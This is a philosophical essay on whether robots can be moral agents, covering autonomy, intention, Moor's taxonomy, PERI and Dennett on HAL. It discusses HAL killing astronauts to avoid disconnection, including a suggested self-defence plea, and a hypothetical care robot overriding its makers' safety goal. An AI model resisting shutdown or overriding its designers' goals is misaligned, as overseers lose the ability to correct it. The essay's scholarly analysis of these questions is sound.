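# Whether agentive robots could be moral agents, and why research still relies on imagined ones

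## Moral agents, moral patients and the robots of fiction

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly for moral reasons, and that others can hold responsible for what it does. Ordinary adult humans are the standard example. Philosophers and engineers have long disputed whether a robot could be one. Psychologists study how people judge robots that cause or suffer harm.

Swiderska and Küster (2020) wrote in *Robots as Malevolent Moral Agents* that moral agency in a robot comprises autonomy, intentionality and responsibility towards another, and that robots with all of these are "still a matter of science fiction". Research had therefore relied on text vignettes, short written scenarios that participants read and judge. In those scenarios a person harmed or helped a robot, and participants said how much of a mind they thought the robot had. Swiderska and Küster made the robot the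 attacker instead, which to their knowledge no systematic study had done before. Their robot was still imaginary, and participants saw it only in written stories, rendered pictures and computer animations.

The two researchers take their three conditions from the philosopher John Sullins and claim that no robot in the world satisfies them. Sullins (2006), in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, used the same conditions to argue for nearly the opposite. He defended the moral agency of robots at the "humble level" of the technology of his day, when the robots in people's homes were vacuum cleaners and toys, and concluded that even these could count as moral agents "of a sort". This makes him an odd authority for the researchers' claim, especially since robots had improved a good deal in the fourteen years before they made it.

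### Two readings of the same conditions

Most of the disagreement comes from how strictly one reads the conditions for moral agency. On a behavioural reading, a machine meets a condition if its behaviour is best described that way. On a demanding reading, it does so only if it has the capacity that grounds praise and blame in humans. Sullins reads all three conditions behaviourally, saying, for instance, that a robot's beliefs about its duties "do not have to be real beliefs". Swiderska and Küster do not state their standard, but their phrase "truly agentive" suggests the demanding reading.

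The philosophical literature has a similar division under other names. Behdadi and Munthe (2020), in *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, contrast a "standard" view with a "functionalist" one. The standard view requires rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience such as the feeling of pain. Functionalists require only certain behaviours and reactions, which defenders of the standard view regard only as signs of the required capacities. This division closely matches the two readings, but not exactly, because people who require the real capacity can disagree about which capacity it is. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, calls criteria like Sullins's "highly revisionary" and holds machines to stricter ones, but denies that a moral agent has to feel anything.

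The usual argument for the behavioural reading is that nobody has direct access to anyone else's mind, so we ascribe intentions and moral agency to other people based on what they do and say. Sullins adds that nobody could prove intentionality in the strongest sense even for humans. If behaviour is enough for humans, it seems arbitrary to ask more of a machine. But how people detect moral agency does not necessarily settle what it is. Behdadi and Munthe report a position on which moral agency requires a conscious mind, but we can still, as a practical rule, treat anything that shows the usual signs as if it had one.

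The opposing view draws on an intuition about effort. Haksar (1998), in *The inner life and the Kantian view*, observes that a computer that solves a mathematical problem is not heroic, however ingenious the solution. Kantians think the same holds of doing one's duty against temptation, because moral effort makes sense only from an internal point of view. A critic can reply that temptation, too, can be described in terms of dispositions to behave, but Kantians will answer that this description leaves out the struggle.

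Sullins's position is less bold than his conclusion suggests. He counts the modest robots of 2006 as moral agents only at some "levels of abstraction", a term he takes from the philosophers Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders for a choice of which features of a thing to attend to. If we attend only to the mechanics of the body, even a human being shows no agency. Sullins describes a robot that would be a full moral agent, a nurse that understands its part in a health system's duty to the patient, but he too concedes that no such machine was "currently on offer" in 2006.

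"Science fiction" might therefore mean two different things. On the behavioural reading, robots do not yet behave in the required way, but engineers may change that, so a statement made in 2020 could be out of date a few years later. On the demanding reading, a more capable robot may change nothing, because the objection is not about what the robot can do. Müller (2020) wrote in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* that there may not yet be any artificial moral agents in the stronger senses of the term. Whether there could ever be any depends on which capacity one thinks belongs in the definition.

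The disagreement is unresolved. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) defines an AI's "own ethics" by what the system does, such as deriving principles and revising them, and explicitly leaves open whether full moral agency and responsibility need consciousness. Behdadi and Munthe suspect that the parties are often addressing different questions. They would stop searching for the conditions of moral agency and ask instead how far to include machines in practices such as blaming. That approach is reasonable for anyone who has to write a policy. But a person deciding whether to blame a robot will presumably want to know whether the blame is fitting, which again raises the question of what moral agency requires.

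### An infant, a bear, a corporation and a vacuum cleaner

An agent is anything that performs acts. In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma counts people and dogs as agents but not trees, because growing leaves is not an act. A moral agent is also accountable for its acts. In *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) imagines that something named Tommy has destroyed a man's house. The man has suffered a loss whether Tommy is a gust of wind, a giraffe or a human, but it makes sense to ask whether Tommy did wrong only if he is human.

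Brey (2014) notes that philosophers have no generally agreed definition of a moral agent, and existing definitions group together features that can occur separately, such as having duties, acting competently in moral matters and deserving blame. The definition at the start of this section follows Semler's, which combines acting from moral reasons with being responsible.

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong or benefit, and that matters morally for its own sake. *Agents versus recipients* (Haksar, 1998) calls such beings "recipients" and shows that moral theories disagree about which beings qualify. Kantians hold that only persons are moral agents or recipients, and that cruelty to animals is wrong because it may indirectly harm persons. Utilitarians hold that we owe consideration to every being that has feelings, whether or not it can be held responsible for its actions.

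An infant is a moral patient but not a moral agent. It cannot tell right from wrong, yet according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, most people give infants the same high moral status as adults. A toddler does act, but on Semler's account it lacks moral concepts and so is not yet a moral agent.

Suppose a bear breaks into a tent and eats the campers' food. The bear is an agent, but it is not a thief, because theft requires some grasp of what belongs to whom. Nor would the campers expect it to feel guilty. It is still a moral patient, since a ranger who tormented it would wrong it. Not everyone puts animals wholly outside moral agency. Sullins thinks a good guide dog deserves moral praise, and he entertains the idea that it has "some meagre moral responsibilities", though he grants that this is contentious.

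Corporations are harder to classify. People do make moral demands on organisations. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collectives and moral agency* (1998), Haksar gives the example of telling the International Monetary Fund that it ought to do more for poorer countries. The Fund is therefore a moral agent in a weak sense, but not in the Kantian sense, which Haksar tests by asking whether a wrongdoer could deserve to suffer. The Fund could not. A corporation may thus be a moral agent without being a moral patient, which is unusual. Defenders of robotic moral agency sometimes cite corporations as agents that lack consciousness, but the comparison is imperfect because, as Semler observes, a corporation has conscious members and a robot does not.

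A robot vacuum cleaner steers around the furniture with no one controlling it, so it is autonomous in the engineer's sense. Sullins himself holds that this kind of autonomy is not enough for moral agency, because bacteria and computer viruses have it too. There is also no evidence that a vacuum cleaner can be better or worse off from its own point of view, so it is a poor candidate for a moral patient.

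A robot's owner may shout at it as though it ought to have known better. The owner then shows a trace of perceived moral agency, which is the degree to which people regard something as a moral agent, whether or not it is one. Psychological experiments measure perceptions of this general kind. When Swiderska and Küster asked participants how far a robot could plan its actions, remember events or tell right from wrong, the ratings measured the participants' perceptions rather than the robot's abilities. The word "agency" can also mislead, because in such studies it means a group of perceived mental abilities, including memory and communication, and a being could have many of these without being answerable for anything.

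### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, sorts machines into different kinds of ethical agent rather than giving a simple yes or no. The weakest kind is the ethical impact agent, whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner arrive at appointments on time. So do the robotic camel jockeys of Qatar, which reduced the demand for child riders.

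An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are a device that warns a pilot when the ground is near and a cash machine that checks the balance and pays out the right amount. A computer that a virus has configured to send spam is an example of an implicit unethical agent.

Explicit ethical agents can identify ethically relevant information in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor imagines a robot that distributes aid after a hurricane and has to decide whom to help first. Full ethical agents can do all this and also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, which people usually attribute to themselves. Normal adult humans are Moor's only uncontroversial example.

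Moor advised engineers to aim for explicit ethical agents, which he still considered futuristic in 2009, and to leave full ones to speculation. The behavioural and demanding readings disagree about the boundary between the two. In an earlier version of the essay, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) defined an explicit ethical agent as one that has general principles of conduct, "or at least" acts as if it had them. That clause is no problem for the behavioural reading, but on the demanding reading it concedes the main point, because acting as if one had principles is not the same as having them. Moor did not treat explicit agents as answerable in the way humans are. If one malfunctioned, he would hold it causally responsible and have it repaired.

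*Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (2026) uses his scheme to identify the machines whose moral decisions people should be able to challenge, which are the explicit agents. It also says that these machines lack some marks of a traditional moral agent, including a sense of self and the ability not to do the right thing.

### What fictional robots have

Some of the best-known robots of fiction have that last ability, and others lack it. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, in which factory-made workers rise against the human race and nearly exterminate it. Čapek's robots can do wrong or decline to. They have a grievance and act on it, and near the end two of them each offer to die in the other's place.

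Isaac Asimov's robots have three laws imprinted on their brains. They must not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. They must obey orders unless doing so would break the first law, and they may protect themselves only if that breaks neither of the first two. Moor classes them as explicit ethical agents because they consult principles before acting. He also points out that the laws might work badly in practice, because the ban on harmful inaction could send robots roaming the world to prevent accidents. It is less clear whether such a robot deserves credit for its good conduct, since a robot that cannot disobey fails the test of being able to do wrong. Moor sees no reason why a machine should need a base nature to overcome, and asks why robots could not be more like angels than we are.

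HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), learns that two astronauts mean to disconnect it and kills most of the crew. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has argued that a machine like HAL could be guilty of murder, and many viewers would probably find this intuitive.

These characters all have inner lives that their writers gave them. When Čapek writes that his robots resent their makers, it is true within the play. Observers of a real machine have to infer any inner life from its behaviour, its design and perhaps a record of its computations. An experimenter who writes a vignette can, like a novelist, stipulate that the robot meant to do what it did, although participants may not believe it. This is convenient, but Müller asks how much of the philosophy of AI concerns an imagined technology rather than the actual one, and the same question applies to experiments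 about robots that nobody has built.

### A care robot and a falling man

Robot caregivers appear as examples in both the philosophy and the psychology. Sullins asks whether a robot in a nurse's place would have the nurse's duties, and in the first of Swiderska and Küster's vignettes, an old man trips near a caregiver robot.

Suppose an old man is walking down the corridor of a care home beside a robot assigned to look after him. The robot runs on its own software, with no operator. The man trips. The robot's cameras register the stumble in time for it to catch him, and its arms are strong enough to hold him, but it does not move and he breaks his hip.

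The man is a moral patient on any view, and the robot is at least an ethical impact agent, because its staying still affected him. If its designers had given it a reflex to extend its arms whenever a person tilts too far, it would be an implicit ethical agent with a fault. It would be an explicit ethical agent if it had weighed the risk of a fall against, for example, the man's standing request that nobody touch him. Asimov's laws would have required the robot to catch him.

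If a human nurse had been there, the family would ask whether she saw him stumble and why she did nothing, and they would blame her if she had no good answer. Sullins considers three possible views of the same situation with a robot in her place. The robot's appearance or clever programming may create only the illusion of a moral situation. The situation may be partly moral, but with the robot lacking something that a full moral agent has. Or its moral character may be as real as it was with the nurse, which is the view Sullins defends.

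Small changes to the facts can change who is blamed. If the robot were a telerobot, meaning that a remote human operator made its important decisions, the family would question the operator. If its cameras had failed, they would question whoever maintained the robot. In the scene as described, the cameras worked and nobody was controlling the robot.

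## Autonomy, from running without an operator to having values of one's own

The care robot that let the old man fall was running on its own software, so a roboticist would call it autonomous. Philosophers usually require more before they hold anyone responsible. The word comes from the Greek for "self" and "law", and an autonomous person in this older sense lives by values over which she has some control. Hakli and Mäkelä note in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016) that the media have largely adopted the engineers' usage. A newspaper can therefore call a machine autonomous even if the machine has had no influence over any of its goals.

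### Running without an operator

Sullins divides robots into telerobots and autonomous robots. Telerobots, such as NASA's Mars rovers and the Predator drone, have operators who supply the intelligence the machines lack, as well as the moral reasoning. Sullins would therefore direct any praise or blame at the people who design, program and use them. He does see a moral problem with remote control, because an operator far from the scene may find it easier to decide to harm someone.

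An autonomous robot makes at least some of the major decisions about its actions using its own programming. These decisions may be as simple as a vacuum cleaner's route across a floor, or as hard as a future robot caregiver's choice between its own interests and a patient's. In Sullins's view, the programmers keep part of the responsibility, much as parents influence their children's moral decisions without being the only cause of them. Sullins counts a robot as autonomous only when it is not "temporarily behaving" as a telerobot, so a delivery robot that drives itself along the pavement but lets a remote worker steer it across busy roads would lose its autonomy at each crossing.

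Sullins says a robot has effective autonomy if it acts without anyone's direct control and achieves its goals. The better it is at achieving them, the more agency he ascribes to it. If several machines act together, he asks the same questions about the group.

Autonomy in this sense is largely a measure of skill. A missile with good guidance software has more effective autonomy than one with bad software, but neither helped choose its target. Sullins finds this autonomy even in bacteria and computer viruses, and he relies on his other two conditions to pick out responsible agents. He still thinks that some things with autonomy alone may deserve moral consideration. He deliberately keeps the autonomy condition weak because he doubts that even humans have "radical autonomy".

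### Personal autonomy

*Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) places the two senses of "autonomy" on a single spectrum. Machine autonomy, which a self-driving car has and a remote-controlled car lacks, is at the low end. The personal autonomy of some mature humans is at the high end, and philosophers commonly explain it by two sets of conditions.

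Authenticity conditions require that a person's values and desires be her own and not the product of manipulation, oppression or undue influence. Competency conditions require that she be able to reflect critically on her values and adopt aims in light of that reflection, and that she have certain attitudes towards herself, such as self-respect and self-trust. A woman whose family has taught her that her opinions are worthless may reason well and still lack autonomy, because she does not think she is entitled to decide how to live.

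Having preferences is therefore not enough for autonomy. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues that a person must also want to have the desires she acts on, as a contented smoker does but a reluctant one does not. Other philosophers reply that oppression can produce these higher-order desires too, so someone may sincerely endorse a way of life that others have forced on her. An autonomous person also needs worthwhile options. Joseph Raz imagines a man stuck in a pit whose only choice is whether to drink a drop of water now or later. Few would say that he directs his own life.

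Formosa and colleagues argue that current AI systems fall short of nearly all of this. These systems weigh options against criteria supplied by their developers, and they cannot revise their basic values. A language model may produce the sentence "I respect myself", but Formosa and colleagues think it lacks the self-understanding that self-respect requires. They even deny these systems the basic agency they grant to a bacterium, because the bacterium steers towards nutrients to survive, while the machine optimises an outcome that somebody else specified.

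Part of this case depends on facts that change from one generation of machines to the next, such as whether they can learn from experience while in use. The part about where their values come from is less likely to become outdated. Formosa and colleagues compare AI systems to people who grew up under strong "oppressive socialization", because training data and human feedback impose the systems' values from outside. But the comparison supports the case less than it seems to, because people with oppressive upbringings are still moral agents, and others hold them responsible for most of what they do, though perhaps with some allowance. On this account, AI systems differ because they cannot revise the values others have imposed on them. This is again a claim about competence, and engineers may one day build systems that can revise their values.

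### PERI and the globe

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and AI researcher, thinks that no future robot will do better. His example is PERI, a robot in his laboratory that holds a globe. Dropping the globe represents doing something morally bad, and holding on to it represents doing something good. According to Sullins, PERI's program, which humans wrote, entirely determines which of these happens. If the programmers added a random factor, PERI might surprise them, but chance would then determine whether the globe fell. Bringsjord concludes that PERI does not choose freely in either case and is not a moral agent.

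Simon (2020), in *The Nonexistent Moral Agency of Robots*, describes a second version, in which PERI follows a theorem prover, a program that deduces which action is advisable. Bringsjord thinks this changes nothing, because humans built the prover too. Joseph Emile Nadeau, whom Sullins also discusses, drew the opposite conclusion about theorem provers. He held that an action is free only if the agent has fully thought out the reasons for it, and that only a strictly logical theorem prover does this. In his view, humans are not free, and robots with such provers would be the first moral agents on Earth.

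PERI is more an illustration than an experiment, since nobody doubted that it would follow its program. The inference from "humans wrote the program" to "the robot did not choose" needs testing. Sullins replies that upbringing is also a kind of programming. People get their beliefs, goals and desires from culture, education and brain chemistry, so if outside causes disqualify PERI, they disqualify people too. He infers that moral agency cannot require the robust free will that Bringsjord demands.

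This reply succeeds against the argument as Bringsjord states it. The choice between program and chance is a version of an old puzzle about free will, and it arises for any agent. Either earlier causes settle what a person decides, or the decision is partly random. Bringsjord would have to show that human decisions are neither, and his example of a robot with a globe cannot show that. Many philosophers are compatibilists, who hold that people can be responsible even if earlier causes settle everything they do. A compatibilist has no reason to think PERI's program disqualifies it merely because the program is a cause.

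But the reply does not show that PERI is autonomous. Some causes might undermine autonomy while others leave it intact, and people already distinguish between teaching someone and hypnotising him. Simon looks for such a difference between parents and programmers. Parents do not pick each of their child's genes, whereas programmers decide explicitly what a robot will be able to do, including whether it will have a random factor. The idea is promising, although it fits PERI better than a machine that learns.

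Simon's other argument is weaker. It uses research on twins to show that the environment does not wholly program people. If one identical twin is depressed, the other has about a 50 per cent chance of being depressed, compared with about 25 per cent for fraternal twins. But nobody chooses their genes either, so an inherited disposition is no more a person's own doing than a taught one.

### The argument from engineered origins

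Hakli and Mäkelä accept that outside causes may determine human character too, but claim that engineering is the wrong kind of cause. They grant the robot every capacity, which avoids the usual stalemate in which sceptics name a capacity that robots lack and roboticists answer that they can build it into the next generation. Their imagined machine is conscious, has emotions, reflects critically on its values and adopts those that it thinks reasons best support. They ask whether this guarantees moral agency, and answer "Not necessarily!", because it matters how the machine acquired its capacities. Three years later, in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) make the stronger claim that products of engineering cannot be autonomous in the sense that matters for responsibility.

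Their argument relies on an account of autonomy that the philosopher Alfred Mele published in 1995. It uses the term "pro-attitude", which covers values, preferences, desires and anything else that inclines an agent towards something. The premises are roughly these:

1. Only an agent with some degree of autonomy can be morally responsible.
2. An agent lacks autonomy with respect to any compelled pro-attitude, meaning one that it cannot shed and did not itself arrange to be stuck with.
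3. Every robot has some pro-attitudes that its engineers gave it, because without them it would do nothing and would not even learn.
4. A robot cannot shed these built-in pro-attitudes.
5. The built-in pro-attitudes guide what the robot later learns and does.

Hence the robot's actions are rooted in compelled pro-attitudes, which undermines its responsibility for them.

The link between responsibility and autonomy is the least controversial part of the argument. *Artificial Moral Agency* (Gudmunsen, 2023), a University of Leeds doctoral thesis, describes it as generally accepted. Sullins accepts it too, but only if "autonomy" has the engineer's meaning, so anyone who reads the conditions of moral agency behaviourally can reject the argument at its first step. The other premises are for people who think moral agency requires a more demanding kind of autonomy and wonder whether a robot could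 have it.

### Identical minds with different pasts

Mele supports the second premise with a story about two philosophers. Ann works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth is equally talented but values many things above philosophy, for reasons she has refined over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. When persuasion fails, he hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to instil the same values in Beth and erase any that compete with them. Beth now loves her long days in the office. If she reflects critically on her new life, she approves of it, just as Ann does of hers.

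Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not. If he is right, two agents can be alike in every relevant psychological respect and still differ in autonomy, so autonomy must depend partly on an agent's history. Frankfurt disagrees. He holds that a person who identifies with the motives behind her actions is responsible for those actions, however she came to identify with them. The philosopher Michael McKenna finds it "jarring" to say this of someone like Beth, and most people would probably agree with him.

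The story does not transfer easily to robots, however, because Beth had values of her own for the dean to destroy, whereas a robot fresh from the factory has no earlier values to lose. Mele anticipates this difficulty by imagining a devil who creates an agent with values it cannot shed. The devil has not overridden any earlier values, but Mele still counts the agent's values as compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä think that robots are in the same position as this agent.

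A later case of Mele's is a problem for them. Diana lives in a universe where earlier causes settle everything, and she knows enough to predict it all. She assembles a human zygote atom by atom so that Ernie, the man it becomes, will perform a certain action thirty years later. Ernie grows up with ideal self-control and performs the action after rational deliberation. Mele has suggested that compatibilists should regard Ernie as free and responsible, since in such a universe his zygote's origin is not significantly different from any normal zygote's. Gudmunsen reports a similar split in the work of the philosopher John Martin Fischer. Fischer does not hold a grown man responsible if neuroscientists manipulate him into killing someone. But if they programmed him at the beginning of his life to reason selfishly, and he kills as a result, Fischer thinks that his way of reasoning is still his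 own.

Ernie and the devil's creature both owe their characters to a designer. The important difference may be that the creature is stuck with its values, while Ernie, who has ideal self-control, presumably has some power over his. If so, being designed does not by itself undermine autonomy, and the argument depends heavily on the claim that robots cannot shed the goals their engineers gave them.

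### Upbringing and built-in drives

Hakli and Mäkelä illustrate the shedding of values with the story of a soldier's son. His tyrannical father brings him up to share his values, and he becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he begins to feel uncomfortable. He reflects on his aims, goes through a long crisis, gives up nearly everything he believed and becomes a peace activist. They say the story is plausible for a human being, but they doubt that one could even imagine it of a robot.

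It is a fair answer to Sullins's comparison between upbringing and programming. Even a harsh education usually leaves people able to reject much of what it taught them. When someone can't, for example because a cult indoctrinated her from birth, people begin to doubt that her choices as an adult are her own.

But education and evolution both shape people. Gudmunsen points out that humans have no choice about desiring sugar and salt, and that they have also evolved responses to danger and to newborn babies. These drives fit Mele's description of compelled pro-attitudes rather well, since nobody arranged to have them and hardly anyone can get rid of them. They also guide what children learn, much as built-in goals guide a robot's learning. Hakli and Mäkelä cannot reply that evolution is not an agent, because they say that compulsion does not need an agent behind it. Their argument therefore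 seems to count against humans as well, which was Sullins's complaint about Bringsjord.

They could answer that human drives control too little of a person's life to matter. A person cannot give up hunger, but she can give up her ambition, her religion or her career, and these shape most of her life. This answer is reasonable, but it makes the argument depend on how much of a robot's conduct its fixed goals control, compared with how much of a human's conduct drives control. The extent of that control could vary from one robot to another, so it cannot support a conclusion about all products of engineering.

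### A robot that revises its values

Many robots learn, and Hakli and Mäkelä acknowledge that the results can surprise even the designers, but they deny that learning makes a robot autonomous. In reinforcement learning, a standard method, a machine tries actions, a reward function chosen by engineers scores the results, and the machine comes to favour actions that score well. Hakli and Mäkelä treat the reward function as a pro-attitude that the robot cannot shed, and they conclude that everything the robot learns reflects the engineers' choice.

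A reward function may not be something the robot values. It often belongs to the training procedure, and the finished machine may run without it, which makes it more like a teacher's marking scheme than a pupil's desires. Hakli and Mäkelä call it a pro-attitude by "taking the intentional stance", which means interpreting a system as if it had beliefs and desires. But even if the robot doesn't value the reward function, any goals it acquired in training still came from a process that engineers set up, and it may be no more able to drop those goals than to drop a reward function.

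A greater difficulty is that Hakli and Mäkelä granted at the start that their imagined robot can reflect on its values and adopt those it thinks reasons best support. Suppose a care home buys such a robot, and its makers have given it the goal of keeping residents safe above all else. After several years it decides that the residents' independence matters more, and it stops preventing them from taking walks alone. If the robot has really given up its original goal, the fourth premise is false of it.

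Hakli and Mäkelä have two possible answers. One is that the robot only appears to have changed, because it still serves some deeper goal, such as the residents' welfare, that its makers also put there. This may well be true, but something similar is probably true of the mercenary. He began to reconsider because the killing made him uncomfortable, and he did not choose to be the kind of person who reacts that way. Anyone who revises some values has to rely on others, so nobody would be autonomous if autonomy required an agent to have chosen every value it starts with.

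The other answer is better. Beth also reflects critically, but the brainwashers made sure her reflection would endorse her new life. A manufacturer might likewise build a robot whose deliberations always end where the manufacturer wants, and an observer who saw only the deliberations might not notice. To find out whether a robot can shed its goals, one would need to know whether good reasons against a goal could lead the robot to abandon it, including reasons its makers would dislike. The answer depends on how the robot works now, and knowing that someone engineered it does not settle the question.

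### Whether anyone can design an autonomous agent

Gudmunsen thinks Hakli and Mäkelä are answering the wrong opponents. They point out that autonomy is possible even if earlier causes determine everything, but Frankfurt and Fischer accept this and would still count many designed agents as responsible. Hakli and Mäkelä need a condition that ordinary human histories meet and the histories of designed agents don't.

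Gudmunsen proposes a condition called "Agentless Sources", under which an agent is not autonomous in doing something, and cannot be responsible for it, if another agent's action is the causal source of what it does. The causal source of an action is the cause most strongly and reliably connected to it. A woman's decision to travel home is normally the causal source of her journey, because she would go in most circumstances if she decided to and would stay if she did not. If a kidnapper were determined to take her home whatever she decided, the kidnapper's action would be the source.

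Under this condition, parents are not the source of their child's conduct. Their decision to have a child is necessary for everything the child later does, but it does not reliably produce any particular action. Teachers and friends may be the source of a few habits and tastes, but the person is still responsible in general. A designer usually has much more control over a robot's conduct. Gudmunsen discusses artificial servants, robots with full human capacities whose programmers have made them find their deepest fulfilment in serving people. Such a servant might reflect on its life and be glad of it, but its programmers would have left it only one realistic career.

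The weak point of the proposal is the special status it gives to agents. Mele holds that if Beth had acquired Ann's values by passing through a freak electrical field, she would have lost her autonomy just as surely. Gudmunsen's condition implies that she would have kept it, because no agent was involved, and Gudmunsen accepts this result. Fischer asks why it should matter to Ernie's responsibility that an agent made him, particularly if she did so by accident. These cases are hard to explain away. Beth seems to lose the same thing whether a dean or an electrical field changes her values, although only the dean wrongs her.

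Under Gudmunsen's condition, design usually undermines autonomy, but not always. According to the thesis, it does so in every existing designed system and in everything that engineers make by traditional machine learning. Even a designer who wanted to make a free agent would have to give it a particular brain and particular senses, and would remain the source of what it did with them. Choosing its desires at random from a list would not be enough either, because someone has to write the list. Gudmunsen prefers to let artificial agents evolve in an environment where the designer interferes as little as possible, so that evolutionary forces are the source of their actions, as they are of many human actions.

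Gudmunsen (2025), in *Designing responsible agents*, goes further and argues that designed agents can be responsible under all mainstream theories of responsibility, though some theories would constrain the designer much more than others. On a theory like Frankfurt's, the agent's past is no obstacle to responsibility. On Agentless Sources, engineers who wanted a robot to be responsible for its conduct would have to give up much of their control over what it came to value.

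The old man's family can use the same condition to ask whether the robot's failure to catch him came from its designers or from the robot itself. If the designers ranked a patient's request not to be touched above the risk of a fall, and a different ranking would reliably have made the robot catch him, their choice is the likely source of its failure to move. If the robot had formed its own view of such requests over years in the home, and would have formed it under many different designs, the source would be nearer to the robot. Gudmunsen doubts that traditional machine learning could make a robot that independent of its designers' choices.

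## Intention, real or attributed

Suppose the care robot's failure to catch the old man came from the robot itself and not from its designers. His family would still want to know whether it meant to let him fall. People judge a nurse who looks away at the wrong moment differently from one who lets a patient fall because she dislikes him, even if both patients break a hip.

Philosophers use the word "intentional" in two ways, and the debate about machines involves both. In the everyday sense, an intentional act is one somebody does on purpose. In the technical sense, intentionality means being about something. A belief that there is milk in the fridge is about the milk, and so is a desire to drink it. The senses are connected because a person who acts on purpose has a state of mind about what she is trying to achieve.

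### Behaviour that only an intention explains

For Sullins, a robot acts intentionally if its behaviour is complex enough to force observers to speak of a predisposition or "intention" to do good or harm. The actions must seem deliberate and calculated, but no real intention has to lie behind them. He also asks that the robot's apparent intentionality and free will be roughly comparable to those of the agents it deals with, at the level where they interact. This is hard to reconcile with his view that the household robots of his day were moral agents of a sort, since few owners are likely to have thought a robot vacuum cleaner's intentions comparable to their own.

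Sullins's condition applies only when observers are forced to attribute intention because they have no simpler explanation. The owner of a printer may call it spiteful, but she does not need to, because an empty cartridge explains why it stopped. Participants in experiments who rate a robot's intentions may be speaking just as loosely. Whether a simpler explanation is available also depends on the observer. A nurse may be able to explain a robot's delay only by saying that it wanted to let a patient sleep, while an engineer with the robot's logs can point to the instruction that postponed the visit. Sullins accepts this and asks only that the level of abstraction be reasonable. The family would probably find his answer unsatisfying, because whether the robot meant to let the man fall does not seem to depend on who has read the logs.

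### Dennett's intentional stance

Dennett had worked out a similar idea decades earlier in *Intentional Systems* (1971), which considers how a person might predict the moves of a chess computer. From the physical stance, she would trace the electrical energy through the machine, which is possible in principle but impractical. From the design stance, she would follow the program and assume that every part works as designed. By 1971 the best chess computers were already too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. That leaves the intentional stance, in which she assumes that the machine is rational, credits it with certain goals and with information about the board, and works out the best move.

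Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out a general procedure for predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires. The observer decides to treat something as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. Finally, she predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further its goals.

His claims for the strategy grew stronger over the decade. In 1971 he said only that one could predict such systems by ascribing beliefs and desires to them, and that calling these states beliefs or "belief-analogues" made no difference to the predictions. By 1981 he held that any system whose behaviour the strategy predicts well is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". He thought beliefs were perfectly objective, but that one could confirm them only by seeing how well the strategy worked.

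One worry about Dennett's intentional stance is that it works on too many things. Dennett himself applies it to thermostats, clams, apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and lightning, which an electrician told him always wants to find the best way to ground. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett suggests restricting talk of beliefs and wants to cases where it unifies behaviour that a mechanical description would leave unconnected. For example, an animal seeks food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. Saying that the animal is looking for food shows what these have in common, which a physiological description is unlikely to do.

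In 1971 Dennett also separated the intentional stance from questions of moral standing. People adopt it towards a chess computer whether or not the machine is conscious or belongs to the community of moral agents. They can also switch stances at will, taking the intentional stance to play against the computer and the physical stance to repair it. Dennett did not think a machine could be blamed just because people can take the intentional stance towards it, and he set a stricter test for blame when he wrote about HAL.

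### HAL and beliefs about beliefs

In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, Dennett (2020) asks whether HAL murdered the crew members it killed in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The essay first appeared in 1997 as *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?*. Murder requires *mens rea*, or a guilty mind, which may consist of a purpose, a belief or negligence. The law does not require remorse or any other feeling, so cold-blooded killers are not excused for lacking it.

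Dennett thinks many existing programs have purposes and beliefs in this colourless sense. His example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. At one point, Deep Blue took a stray pawn while its own king was under fierce attack. Its designers had not found the move, and Dennett says one of them would never have dared to consider it. He concludes that Deep Blue, not its designers, beat Kasparov. In his view, the designers deserve congratulations in the same way that Kasparov's teachers and parents do when Kasparov wins.

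Deserving credit for a chess game falls well short of full moral responsibility. Deep Blue cannot cheat, and Dennett sees nothing else it could do on a chessboard that would deserve blame. He also holds that moral responsibility requires higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs and desires about one's own beliefs and desires. Frankfurt requires something similar for autonomy. Someone who notices that she wants revenge, for example, can wish that she did not. Deep Blue avoids searching the same line of play twice, but only because it was designed to, and it cannot notice and criticise a bad habit in its own play. HAL seems able to think about its own thoughts, since it remarks that it cannot rid itself of a suspicion about the mission.

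Dennett does not think this is enough, because a moral agent also needs some understanding of human life. A machine might also have the same excuses as a person. If a fault had unbalanced HAL's mind, or if its training had left it unable to respond to reasons, its responsibility would be diminished. Dennett would also plead self-defence for HAL, since the astronauts planned to disconnect it and it may not have understood that this was reversible.

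Dennett's test requires much more than Sullins's does, but it does not clearly require a different kind of evidence. David Wilson, commenting on Dennett's earlier essays, observes that to be consistent Dennett must ascribe higher-order states on the same pragmatic grounds as simple ones, and that he explicitly does so. On those grounds, a machine would have doubts about its own motives if people could predict it only by supposing that it did. Dennett's view is therefore still a behavioural reading, though it requires a great deal of behaviour.

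### Morality without a mind

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) try to do without intention. They defend a "mind-less morality" in which something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility. Sullins builds on their account but also requires apparent intention.

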